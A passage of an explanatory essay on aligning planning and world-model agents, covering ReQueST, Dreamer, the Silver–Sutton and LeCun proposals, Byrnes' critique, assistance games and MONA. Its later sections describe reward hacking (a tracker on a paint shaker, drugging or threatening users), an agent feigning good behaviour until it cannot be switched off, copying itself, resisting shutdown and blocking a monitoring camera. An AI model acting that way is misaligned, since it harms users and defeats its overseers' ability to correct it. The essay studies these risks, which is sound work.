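expected cost + λ × KL(q ‖ p)

where q is the planner's distribution over action sequences and p is a base distribution. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, show that the best distribution is

q*(V) = p(V) × exp(−S(V)/λ) / η

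Here V is a sequence of actions, S(V) is its total cost and η makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we treat cost as negative reward, this is the formula for the KL-penalised optimum in RLHF, with the base distribution p in place of the reference policy and λ in place of β.

The planner can't sample from q* directly, so it samples sequences near its current plan and averages them, giving more weight to those with lower costs. Suppose three samples have costs of 1, 2 and 4, and λ is 1. If we ignore the term that penalises distance from zero control, their weights are proportional to 1, e⁻¹ and e⁻³, which works out to about 71%, 26% and 4%. If their first steering commands are 0.2 to the right, straight ahead and 0.4 to the left, the new plan steers about 0.13 to the right. Williams and colleagues used this method to race a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track. The computer could simulate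 1,200 sequences, each 2.5 seconds long, 40 times per second.

The base distribution is usually random variation around zero control, as in the standard example in *Soft MPCritic* (2026). Williams and colleagues also allow it to be centred on the current plan, which makes the motion smoother, or anywhere between the two. They call the base distribution "roughly analogous to a bayesian prior", but it contains no information about human behaviour in either case. The penalty for a sharp swerve is therefore the same whether the car avoids a pedestrian or hits one, as it would be with a uniformly random reference policy. Centring the base on the current plan also moves the reference with every update, as in TRPO, so the penalty doesn't limit the total change across updates.

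Designers could instead use a human-imitation policy as the base, much as piKL did in Diplomacy. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) comes close to this without training a separate policy. It trains a network to compress short recorded action sequences into codes and to turn them back into actions that suit the current situation. The planner then searches over codes, so it mostly considers action sequences like those in the recordings. This is meant to avoid sequences for which the world model's predictions are unreliable. Even a random code decodes into behaviour that resembles the recordings, so if the recordings show people, the planner gains a kind of human-imitation prior.

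### Asking people about imagined behaviour

PEBBLE and similar methods ask people to judge what the agent has already done. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed asking about imagined behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a world model on recorded experience, then searches for an imagined episode τ that maximises

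J(τ) + λ × ln p(τ)

The second term favours episodes that the world model considers realistic. The first measures how useful a person's judgement would be, and the method uses four versions of it in turn:

- Disagreement among several reward models finds cases where a label is likely to change their predictions.
- High predicted reward finds behaviour that the reward model may be overrating.
- Low predicted reward produces examples of unsafe behaviour.
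- Distance from earlier examples adds variety.

The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The reward models then train on the new labels, and the process repeats until the person is satisfied with the models' predictions. The agent acts only after that, using model predictive control.

A planner that searches for high predicted reward can exploit the reward model's mistakes, but running the same search in advance exposes them so that a person can correct them. In a simple navigation task, the agent trained far from a trap and was then tested close to it. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position and never entered the trap, while agents that learned only from real experience in the training area failed 75% of the time.

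A program supplied these labels. The world model learned from random movements, which could be unsafe outside a simulator. The best setting of λ also varied by task. In a car-racing game, the method worked best when every imagined episode had to be possible under the world model. The navigation task required unrealistic episodes, because the agent could not otherwise get labels for the distant trap.

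### A test with human labellers

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with people in a three-dimensional game. The agent had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge of a platform. The human data came in two parts:

| Purpose | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 15,000 recordings of people exploring carefully | 160 person-hours |
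| First reward model | 500 judgements of random imagined clips | 8 hours |
| Improved reward model | 200 judgements of clips with very high or low predicted reward | 2 hours |

For each judgement, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at every moment of a 50-step clip. The finished agent simulated 128 random action sequences of 100 steps each, carried out the first 50 steps of the top-rated one and planned again. This search is small enough that, by the earlier calculation, the top-rated of 128 equally good plans is overrated by only about 2.6σ.

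The agent ate two apples on average, compared with one for an agent moving at random. A standard reinforcement learning agent, trained on the true reward, ate all three but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the platform. All of these falls were mistakes by the contractors who recorded the exploration. Removing the recordings with falls made no significant difference to the finished agent's safety, so it wasn't necessary to train the world model on real falls.

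In a second version of the game, the distance between two blocks determined the agent's reward from the environment. The standard agent learned to keep its reward high by pushing the blocks apart, and it barely did the task. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, because contractors had marked approaching the blocks as bad. The ReQueST agent still sometimes touched the blocks in the smaller arenas.

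The ReQueST agent also exploited a flaw in its reward. The contractors' curves rewarded being near an apple, so the optimal policy would have been to stand beside one forever. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 100 when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped, which normally meant that the agent had eaten the apple. The agent sometimes earned the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away, and it could repeat this with the same apple.

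The world model was also too inaccurate to show in advance whether the finished agent was safe. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes turned into patches of colour. The researchers instead chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the real game, which developers could not safely do with a dangerous machine. The method also requires people to recognise danger when they see it, and it works best when there are warning signs, unlike when a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly.

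### Later work on preferences and world models

Several later methods combine world models with comparisons. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) reports that a learned world model greatly reduces the amount of real interaction and supplies varied clips for people to compare. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) first train a network to predict how situations change, then build the reward model on that network. On three simulated walking and running tasks, their method performed as well with 50 labels as existing methods did with 500. The network learned how a robot's body moves without needing examples of human behaviour, and this knowledge helped in the same way that pretraining helps a language reward model.

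Searching for informative episodes is slow, and people have to wait while the computer prepares each batch. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) avoid the search with DROPJ, which lets a person play for a few minutes inside the learned simulator, where crashing a car does no harm. People then compare clips from these sessions and say whether safety was the reason for their choice.

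The label depends on the reason for the preference. In one setting, the target probability that the better clip wins is 75% for an ordinary preference and 100% for a safety preference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 75% corresponds to a reward gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.1, but no finite gap reaches 100%, so training on a safety preference keeps pushing the two scores apart. Plain comparisons can't distinguish a slightly worse clip from a dangerous one.

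In car-racing experiments with real users, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that the play sessions greatly reduced computing time. They also found that safety reasons could make the finished agent safer, but sometimes worsened its performance or another aspect of safety. The approach requires someone who can operate the simulated machine well enough to produce useful examples.

People can also correct the world model itself. *RENEW* (2026) applies the Bradley–Terry method to the model's predictions, using human comparisons to make them more faithful to reality rather than to specify a goal.

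### Minecraft with and without human recordings

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data or a specially designed sequence of lessons. Every agent the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps per second. The result shows that an agent can learn a world model and a long sequence of skills without data on human behaviour. Because the reward came from the game, the result doesn't show that a reward model could have guided the agent to diamonds.

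Dreamer 4 learned without playing the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained its world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They then trained a policy to imitate the players and a reward model to predict when a task was complete, using events logged in the recordings. Finally, they trained the policy further inside the world model.

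That last stage includes a KL penalty toward a frozen copy of the imitation policy, with a coefficient of 0.3. Like RLHF, Dreamer 4 therefore uses a human-imitation prior as both the starting point and the reference policy. Its coefficient isn't directly comparable to β in RLHF, because its learning algorithm uses only whether each result was better or worse than expected, not by how much.

| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
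|---|---|---|
| Source of experience | Its own play | Recorded human play |
| Starting policy | Random weights | Imitation of the players |
| KL penalty toward a human-like policy | No | Yes |
| Diamonds | Found by every trained agent within 100 million steps | Found in 0.7% of one-hour episodes |

The diamond results measure different things, and DreamerV3 had simpler controls. Dreamer 4 also made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for an imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model. Training inside the world model improved on imitation most for the hardest items. The comparisons between agents did not vary the KL penalty, so they do not show how much it contributed.

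Hafner and colleagues say that the penalty keeps the policy within reasonable behaviour. It probably also keeps the policy in situations that the world model predicts well, since the policy and the world model both learned from the same recordings. DreamerV3 didn't need this protection because it could act in the real game, which exposed its world model's errors. A robot that can't safely experiment for 58 days is in a position more like Dreamer 4's.

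Human recordings can also bias a world model. Half of Dreamer 4's training data was clips of a player completing one of the tasks. The researchers did not train the world model's predictions on those clips at this stage, because the model might otherwise have learned to predict success whatever the agent did.

The world model could learn most of what it knew from video without a record of which keys the players pressed. With key presses for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it predicted the effects of actions almost as well as with all of them, reaching 85% of the full-data score on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. An agent could therefore learn how the world works from ordinary video, with relatively few examples of human actions to imitate.

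### Penalties for uncertain predictions

When an agent can't check its world model by acting, designers can subtract a penalty for uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates how uncertain the world model's prediction is for action a in situation s, usually by measuring how much several world models disagree. Suppose plan A has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, while plan B has a predicted reward of 12 and an uncertainty of 4. With λ = 1, A scores 9 and B scores 8, so the planner chooses A. A related method, MOReL, discourages the agent from leaving the situations that its data cover.

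*MOPO* (2020) proves that a policy trained on the penalised reward can do about as well as any policy that stays where the world model's uncertainty is low. The proof assumes that u is at least as large as the model's real error. Disagreement between world models can miss a mistake they all share, as it can with ensembles of reward models. The penalty also doesn't help if every plan is equally uncertain, as in the earlier calculation, because subtracting the same amount from each estimate still leaves the plan with the luckiest estimate ranked first.

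*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies this kind of penalty to policies for real robots. It combines the penalty with PPO, so the policy also changes gradually during training.

An uncertainty penalty serves one purpose of a KL penalty, keeping the agent where its predictions are reliable, without requiring a human-like reference. But if the recordings include many broken vases, the world model can predict breakage confidently, and the penalty will be small. Whether the agent avoids breaking the vase then depends on the reward model.

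## Alignment proposals for agents that learn from experience or plan toward objectives

An agent with no human-imitation prior takes its aims from its reward, or from the costs its planner minimises. Some researchers want to build general-purpose agents like this and have sketched ways to steer them. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose using a neural network to combine real-world measurements into a reward. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, proposes planning under fixed safety objectives. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, expects such agents to become powerful but thinks nobody yet knows how to make them care about people.

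### Grounded rewards and the fitness example

In RLHF, a labeler usually judges a chatbot's advice before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement. They argue that it limits the agent, because training can't reinforce a strategy that the raters don't appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure the effects of the agent's actions, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or the strength of a new material. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

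A single measurement would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so the reward comes from a network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. For simplicity, suppose it uses only two of them:

reward = w₁ × steps + w₂ × sleep

The user also reports how satisfied they are, and those reports adjust the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimization on two levels. At the lower level, the agent changes its behaviour to increase the reward, and at the upper level, the reward network changes the weights to increase the user's satisfaction.

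The table follows two plans through one such correction. Steps and sleep are in standard deviations from the user's normal week.

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Reward with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Reward with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long walks late at night | +3 | −2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Short walks at lunchtime | +1 | +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the initial weights, the agent recommends late walks. The user gets tired and reports low satisfaction, so the network moves weight from steps to sleep, and the agent switches to lunchtime walks without anyone having to compare the plans in advance.

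This proposal needs very little human input. A weekly rating from 1 to 10 provides at most 173 bits a year, while a fitness tracker can record data in each of the year's 525,600 minutes. Because 173 bits can't specify much, the agent has to learn most of what it learns about good and bad outcomes from the measurements. The proposal also has no reference policy, so if the reward network overrates some strange behaviour, no KL penalty discourages the agent from adopting it.

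Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene in the work of long-running agents, and that agents may be harder to interpret if they think in non-human ways. They also see safety benefits. An agent could notice that it was causing distress and change its behaviour, and people could correct a bad reward before it caused serious damage, though they say this does not guarantee perfect alignment. They also point out that real experiments take time, which might slow an AI system's attempts to improve itself.

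### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left Google DeepMind and now leads Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. That was the largest seed round in European history.

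Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the plan from an investor's point of view. The agent will have no pretraining and will not imitate people. It will learn everything, from movement to science, inside "a world built to teach it". This goes further than the 2025 paper, which says only that agents will learn predominantly from experience. One of that paper's main examples, the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million of its own.

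The public statements contain little about safety. Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) praises Silver for thinking carefully about the effects of such systems but names no method. Sovereign AI (2026), the UK government's investment programme, discusses scientific discovery and national benefit. Silver gave more detail in a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, saying that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress if it began making too many paperclips, and would adjust its goals. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research.

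Training in an artificial world has mixed effects on safety. Mistakes there hurt nobody, and developers can observe the agent before it acts elsewhere. But a simulator can run much faster than real time, so the natural brake that Silver and Sutton describe would apply less. Exploration is also a serious obstacle. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II agent, learned very little when its developers removed the human data. Kahn reports that three of the company's new cofounders worked on AlphaStar.

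Sutton cofounded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises his view that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, and that an agent must therefore keep updating what it has learned. If he is right, good behaviour in a simulator is limited evidence about behaviour outside it, and an agent that passes a safety test may later learn something that changes how it acts.

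### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun's design, set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), chooses actions by planning in a learned world model. Each predicted situation s has a cost, which works like a negative reward:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers build in and training cannot change. It covers basic drives, such as avoiding damage and keeping the battery charged. TC is the trainable critic, a network that learns from stored experience to predict future intrinsic cost. If a robot standing near a staircase has a 30% chance of a fall with an intrinsic cost of 10, the critic should learn to give that position a cost of about 3. The planner can then avoid the staircase without simulating the fall.

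In later talks, LeCun divides the agent's goals into a task objective, such as clearing a table, and guardrail objectives that apply to every task. The planner searches for the actions that best satisfy all these objectives together. He calls such systems safe by design because they can only do what satisfies their objectives. An unusual prompt can sometimes bypass a chatbot's safety training, but in LeCun's design a prompt could change the task and not the guardrails. His company, AMI Labs, is developing AI based on world models.

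The claim is reasonable if the guardrails are correct and the world model predicts when a plan would violate them. Engineers can write some guardrails directly, such as a limit on the force of a robot's grip. But a rule that a kitchen robot must keep its knife still when a person is near depends on a network trained on labelled images to detect people. A rule against harming anyone requires a network that recognises harm in all its forms. Such a guardrail is a reward model with the sign reversed, and a planner that compares thousands of plans can find harmful ones that the guardrail wrongly allows.

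The same difficulty affects the intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests that a drive to see joy in nearby people could give an agent something like empathy. But software has to detect the joy, perhaps from smiles and voices, and an agent could produce smiles with jokes, drugs or threats. Keeping this part of the cost constant stops it from drifting during training, but also preserves any mistake until engineers notice it. LeCun expects guardrails to improve gradually through engineering, the way jet engines became safer, so he also relies on people being able to correct the system.

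### Where the agent's motives come from

Byrnes had criticised LeCun's proposal in an earlier essay, and he makes a similar case against Silver and Sutton. He begins with what an agent learns by watching people. If it sees a man stand in a queue and get ice cream, it learns that queuing is possible and leads to ice cream. This gives it no reason to queue unless it already wants ice cream, and no reason to respect the queue if pushing in would work better.

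Pretraining on human text makes a language model tend to do what it has observed people do. If the next letter in the training text is "a", the model learns to output "a" in that context. For an agent that controls a robot arm, predicting what it will see is separate from choosing its own motor commands. It could watch millions of hours of considerate behaviour and get better at predicting considerate people without acting more considerately itself.

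Byrnes therefore treats a chatbot's friendly behaviour as some evidence that it is safe, with caveats about unusual situations and heavy reinforcement learning. He gives almost no weight to the same behaviour in an agent whose motives come from reward, because such an agent benefits from being friendly while people can switch it off, whatever its goals. He expects this kind of agent to be indifferent to people by default and to harm them when that serves its goals.

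The first part of this argument is strong. It fits the earlier finding that human knowledge in a world model or a reward does not by itself make an agent's methods human-like. The prediction of harm also requires that the agent pursues long-term goals, that those goals conflict with human interests, and that the agent is capable enough to act on the conflict. Silver and Sutton want agents with long-term goals and superhuman ability, so the main dispute is whether their reward network would keep those goals from conflicting with human interests.

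### Why changing the weights may not help

Byrnes gives several ways for an agent to exploit the fitness reward. For example, it could take the user's step tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. Suppose that, in the earlier example, this scores +10 for steps while the user sleeps well and scores +1 for sleep. The reward is then 8.2 with the first weights and 5.5 with the second, far above the reward for either honest plan. The paint shaker scores higher than lunchtime walks whenever steps have a positive weight. If steps have zero weight, the reward depends only on sleep, which the agent could increase by drugging the user.

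He imagines a reward network that chooses weights for 100 such measurements. If every combination rewards something dangerous, no method of choosing among them can produce a safe one. Using the satisfaction reports as the reward doesn't avoid the problem, since an agent could threaten or deceive the user into giving good ratings.

Silver and Sutton could reply that a user who found the tracker on a paint shaker would give a very low rating, and the network would adjust. Developers already fix such problems by training an agent, seeing what it does, and changing the reward or the environment if they don't like the result. When the CoastRunners boat circled for points, for example, they could have added rewards for passing markers along the course. Byrnes agrees that this cycle works today and will keep working for some time, but he expects it to fail once an agent can plan around the correction.

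Suppose an agent earns 1 point a day for behaving as intended and 10 points a day for a strategy that its developers would stop. If it starts that strategy immediately and they correct it after 10 days, it earns 100 points from the strategy and 355 from good behaviour over the rest of the year, or 455 in total. If it behaves well for 100 days while arranging things so that nobody can switch it off, it earns 100 points in that time and 2,650 from the strategy afterwards, or 2,750 in total. An agent that predicts these outcomes accurately and is rewarded for the whole year's points would choose the second course, even with no hostility towards its developers. A less capable agent would be caught early, so a long record of successful corrections would not show that the next correction will work.

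An agent may show warning signs, such as failed attempts to hide bad behaviour. Byrnes worries that developers would train those signs away and believe they had solved the problem.

Some danger would remain even with a correct reward function. Agents that plan usually evaluate a new plan with a learned value function, which predicts future reward, before they carry it out. The actual reward can correct a wrong prediction only afterwards, which is too late if the plan was to copy the agent to another computer or to edit its reward. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because their learned values reject it, even though it would be rewarding. Some even take medicine that blocks the drug's effects. LeCun's trainable critic serves as a value function, so it could misjudge an unfamiliar plan even if the intrinsic cost were right.

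### Replies to Byrnes

One objection from readers of the essay was that the same flaws would limit the agents' abilities. An agent that learned to write convincing but false research papers would be a poor researcher, so companies might have to solve reward hacking before they could build anything very powerful. AlphaZero had an advantage because the rules of chess give a reward that is hard to cheat.

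Byrnes answered with the example of a reward button that developers press only when they are sure a project has succeeded, for instance when the money it earned has stayed in their bank account through a waiting period. They do not need to understand the agent's methods, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. Such rewards are rare, but he expects any very capable agent to learn from rare rewards. The button would therefore be enough to train profitable agents until one became able to seize it.

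He concedes that the button would not produce trustworthy alignment research, because researchers have disagreed for years about which arguments are sound and an agent could learn to persuade them. The other commenter was more hopeful, because in many fields checking a solution is easier than finding one. Learned rewards in general work best where people can recognise success, and a false solution to alignment might look successful until it was too late to correct.

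Someone else in the discussion pointed out that the timing of the failure matters. If correction keeps working until AI systems can do most alignment research, those systems may help find a better method. If it fails before they can automate AI research at all, developers will have to invest in alignment to make progress. The dangerous case is a failure between those points, when AI can speed up its own development but people still can't trust its work on safety. Another reader replied that companies have not learned much from earlier failures.

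Another question was whether reinforcement learning produces an agent that pursues reward. Training might instead give the agent a loose collection of habits and aversions, as seems true of many human values. Coordinated deception would then be less likely, but there would be no reason to expect the habits to include concern for people unless the reward had encouraged it.

### Rewards that depend on the agent's thoughts

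Byrnes thinks a good reward function probably exists, because he believes the brain also learns by reinforcement, and most people are both capable and kind to some degree. He hypothesizes that the brain's reward depends on what a person is thinking as well as on what happens to them. He calls such rewards non-behaviorist.

For example, suppose a person finds a lost wallet and could keep it with no chance of discovery. If reward depended only on results, keeping the wallet would earn more reward than returning it. But many people feel bad just thinking about keeping it, which acts as a penalty on the plan. Building a similar penalty into an artificial agent would require a way to read its plans from its internal activity and lower the reward for those that involve deception.

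The weakness is that training could then teach the agent to represent its plans in ways the reader misses, just as it can teach an agent behaviour that a reward model overrates. Byrnes has no finished design and says nobody knows how this part of the human reward system works. In December 2025 he called for a research field for designing reward functions. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he still expected superintelligent AI to be ruthless unless someone invents new techniques.

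### Helpers for human judges

Other proposals try to improve human oversight instead of finding a formula for good behaviour. Recursive reward modeling, from Leike and colleagues' 2018 paper, addresses tasks that people can't judge alone. If an agent designed a computer chip, for example, few people could tell from the design whether it was good, but helper agents could measure its speed, estimate its heat output and look for security flaws. A person would then use the helpers' reports to judge the chip, and those judgements would train the reward model for the agent that designed it.

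Developers would train each helper on an easier task, with its own reward model based on human judgements of its work. If people still couldn't judge that work, developers would train further helpers to assist them. The process depends on each task being easier to evaluate than the one before, and on errors staying small. If a judgement relies on 20 reports and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 33%. Helpers with the same blind spot could also all miss the same flaw.

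This method does not require the main agent to start from a human-imitation prior, but the helpers that evaluate it must explain their findings in language that people understand. Developers would probably use pretrained language models for this, so the method would still depend on a human-imitation prior in the helpers.

### Agents that are uncertain about the reward

In an assistance game, the agent tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing exactly what it is, and treats the person's choices, instructions and corrections as evidence about it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalises this as a game in which the person and the agent share one reward function but only the person knows it.

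The same researchers showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) why this can make an agent accept correction. Let U be the unknown value of an action to the person. The agent can act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person allows the action exactly when U is positive, proposing it is never worse:

average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0)

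Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. Asking first is worth 6 on average, because the person will stop the action if it is bad.

This incentive weakens when the person makes mistakes or the agent becomes more confident. If the person decides wrongly 10% of the time, asking is worth 5, which is still better than acting. But if the agent becomes 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and asking only 8.9, so the agent would rather ignore the person. That would be right if its confidence were justified, but dangerous if the true reward were missing from the possibilities it considered, because more evidence could then make it confident in a wrong answer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that errors in the agent's assumptions can lead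 it to resist being switched off.

Assistance games were long limited to small problems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build structures in Minecraft without being told their goal, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. The assistant significantly reduced the number of actions people needed. To infer goals from actions, any such assistant needs a model of how people act when pursuing a goal. That model relies on assumptions or data about human behaviour, although the assistant does not have to imitate that behaviour itself.

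### Removing the reward for long schemes

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), a method from Google DeepMind (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), prevents an agent from earning reward by setting up a later trick. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that come after it. MONA instead trains each action only on its immediate reward and on an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be in future, so the agent earns nothing from later results that the overseer did not anticipate.

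Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its final reward is the share of tests the program passes.

| Tests the agent writes | Overseer's approval | Later reward | Ordinary training with approval added | MONA, test-writing step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Too easy | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests because they lead to a higher reward later, even though the overseer dislikes them. MONA leaves out that later reward when training the first step, so it favours thorough tests.

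Farquhar and colleagues tried a task of this kind with language models, and ordinary training did teach the agent to write tests that were too easy to pass. In a second experiment, the agent reviewed loan applications in two steps, and ordinary training taught it to pass along information that the first step was supposed to leave out. In a third, a camera monitored an agent pushing boxes into a hole on a small grid. The agent was supposed to push in one box, but ordinary training taught it to block the camera with a box so that it could push in more. Training with MONA prevented the unwanted strategy in all three experiments.

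MONA does not stop an agent from cheating within a single step, and the overseer can still approve a bad action by mistake. It also limits what the agent can do, since the agent will not learn a good long-term strategy if the overseer can't see its value. Silver and Sutton want agents to discover such strategies. Byrnes considers MONA too limiting for this reason, although he agrees that plans nobody understands are dangerous. If an agent starts from random weights, the overseer would also have to guide every stage of learning, which in most tasks would require many judgements or a reward model to supply them.

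### Whether human priors will last

How much all these proposals matter depends partly on whether developers stop using human-imitation priors. The best argument that they will keep them is that a company that leaves out human data has to spend much more on exploration than its competitors do. Agents that work with people also need to know human conventions, which agents trained by self-play in Diplomacy did not learn.

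The prior might also affect the agent's goals. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggests that an optimist would expect language models trained further with reinforcement learning to keep human-like goals, even as they became superintelligent, because they began as imitations of people. Byrnes doubts that this approach will lead to superintelligence.

The opposing argument is that human data saves effort early on but becomes less useful as the agent improves. AlphaGo Zero surpassed its predecessor without any human games, and AlphaProof generated about 1,000 proofs for each human proof it started with. An agent's own earlier policy eventually covers advanced strategies better than a model of people does. Silver and Sutton add that imitation passes on human mistakes. A system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events through spirits,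 and it would need experiments to learn otherwise. This is a good argument against imitation alone but a weaker one against pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, which also lets an agent test its ideas against results.

Board games favour the second view because their rules provide exact rewards and allow unlimited safe practice. For open-ended real-world work, the search argument seems stronger for now, and nobody has shown that a general-purpose agent can learn such work starting from random weights.

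Developers could keep the pretrained prior and still lose its safety benefits. Pretraining would still make useful strategies easy to find, but the reward would increasingly determine which ones the agent kept. Developers have already weakened or removed the KL penalty in much reasoning training, and Byrnes sees small but growing amounts of ruthless behaviour in language models as developers use more reinforcement learning. Risk could therefore rise even if no company decides to train an agent from scratch.
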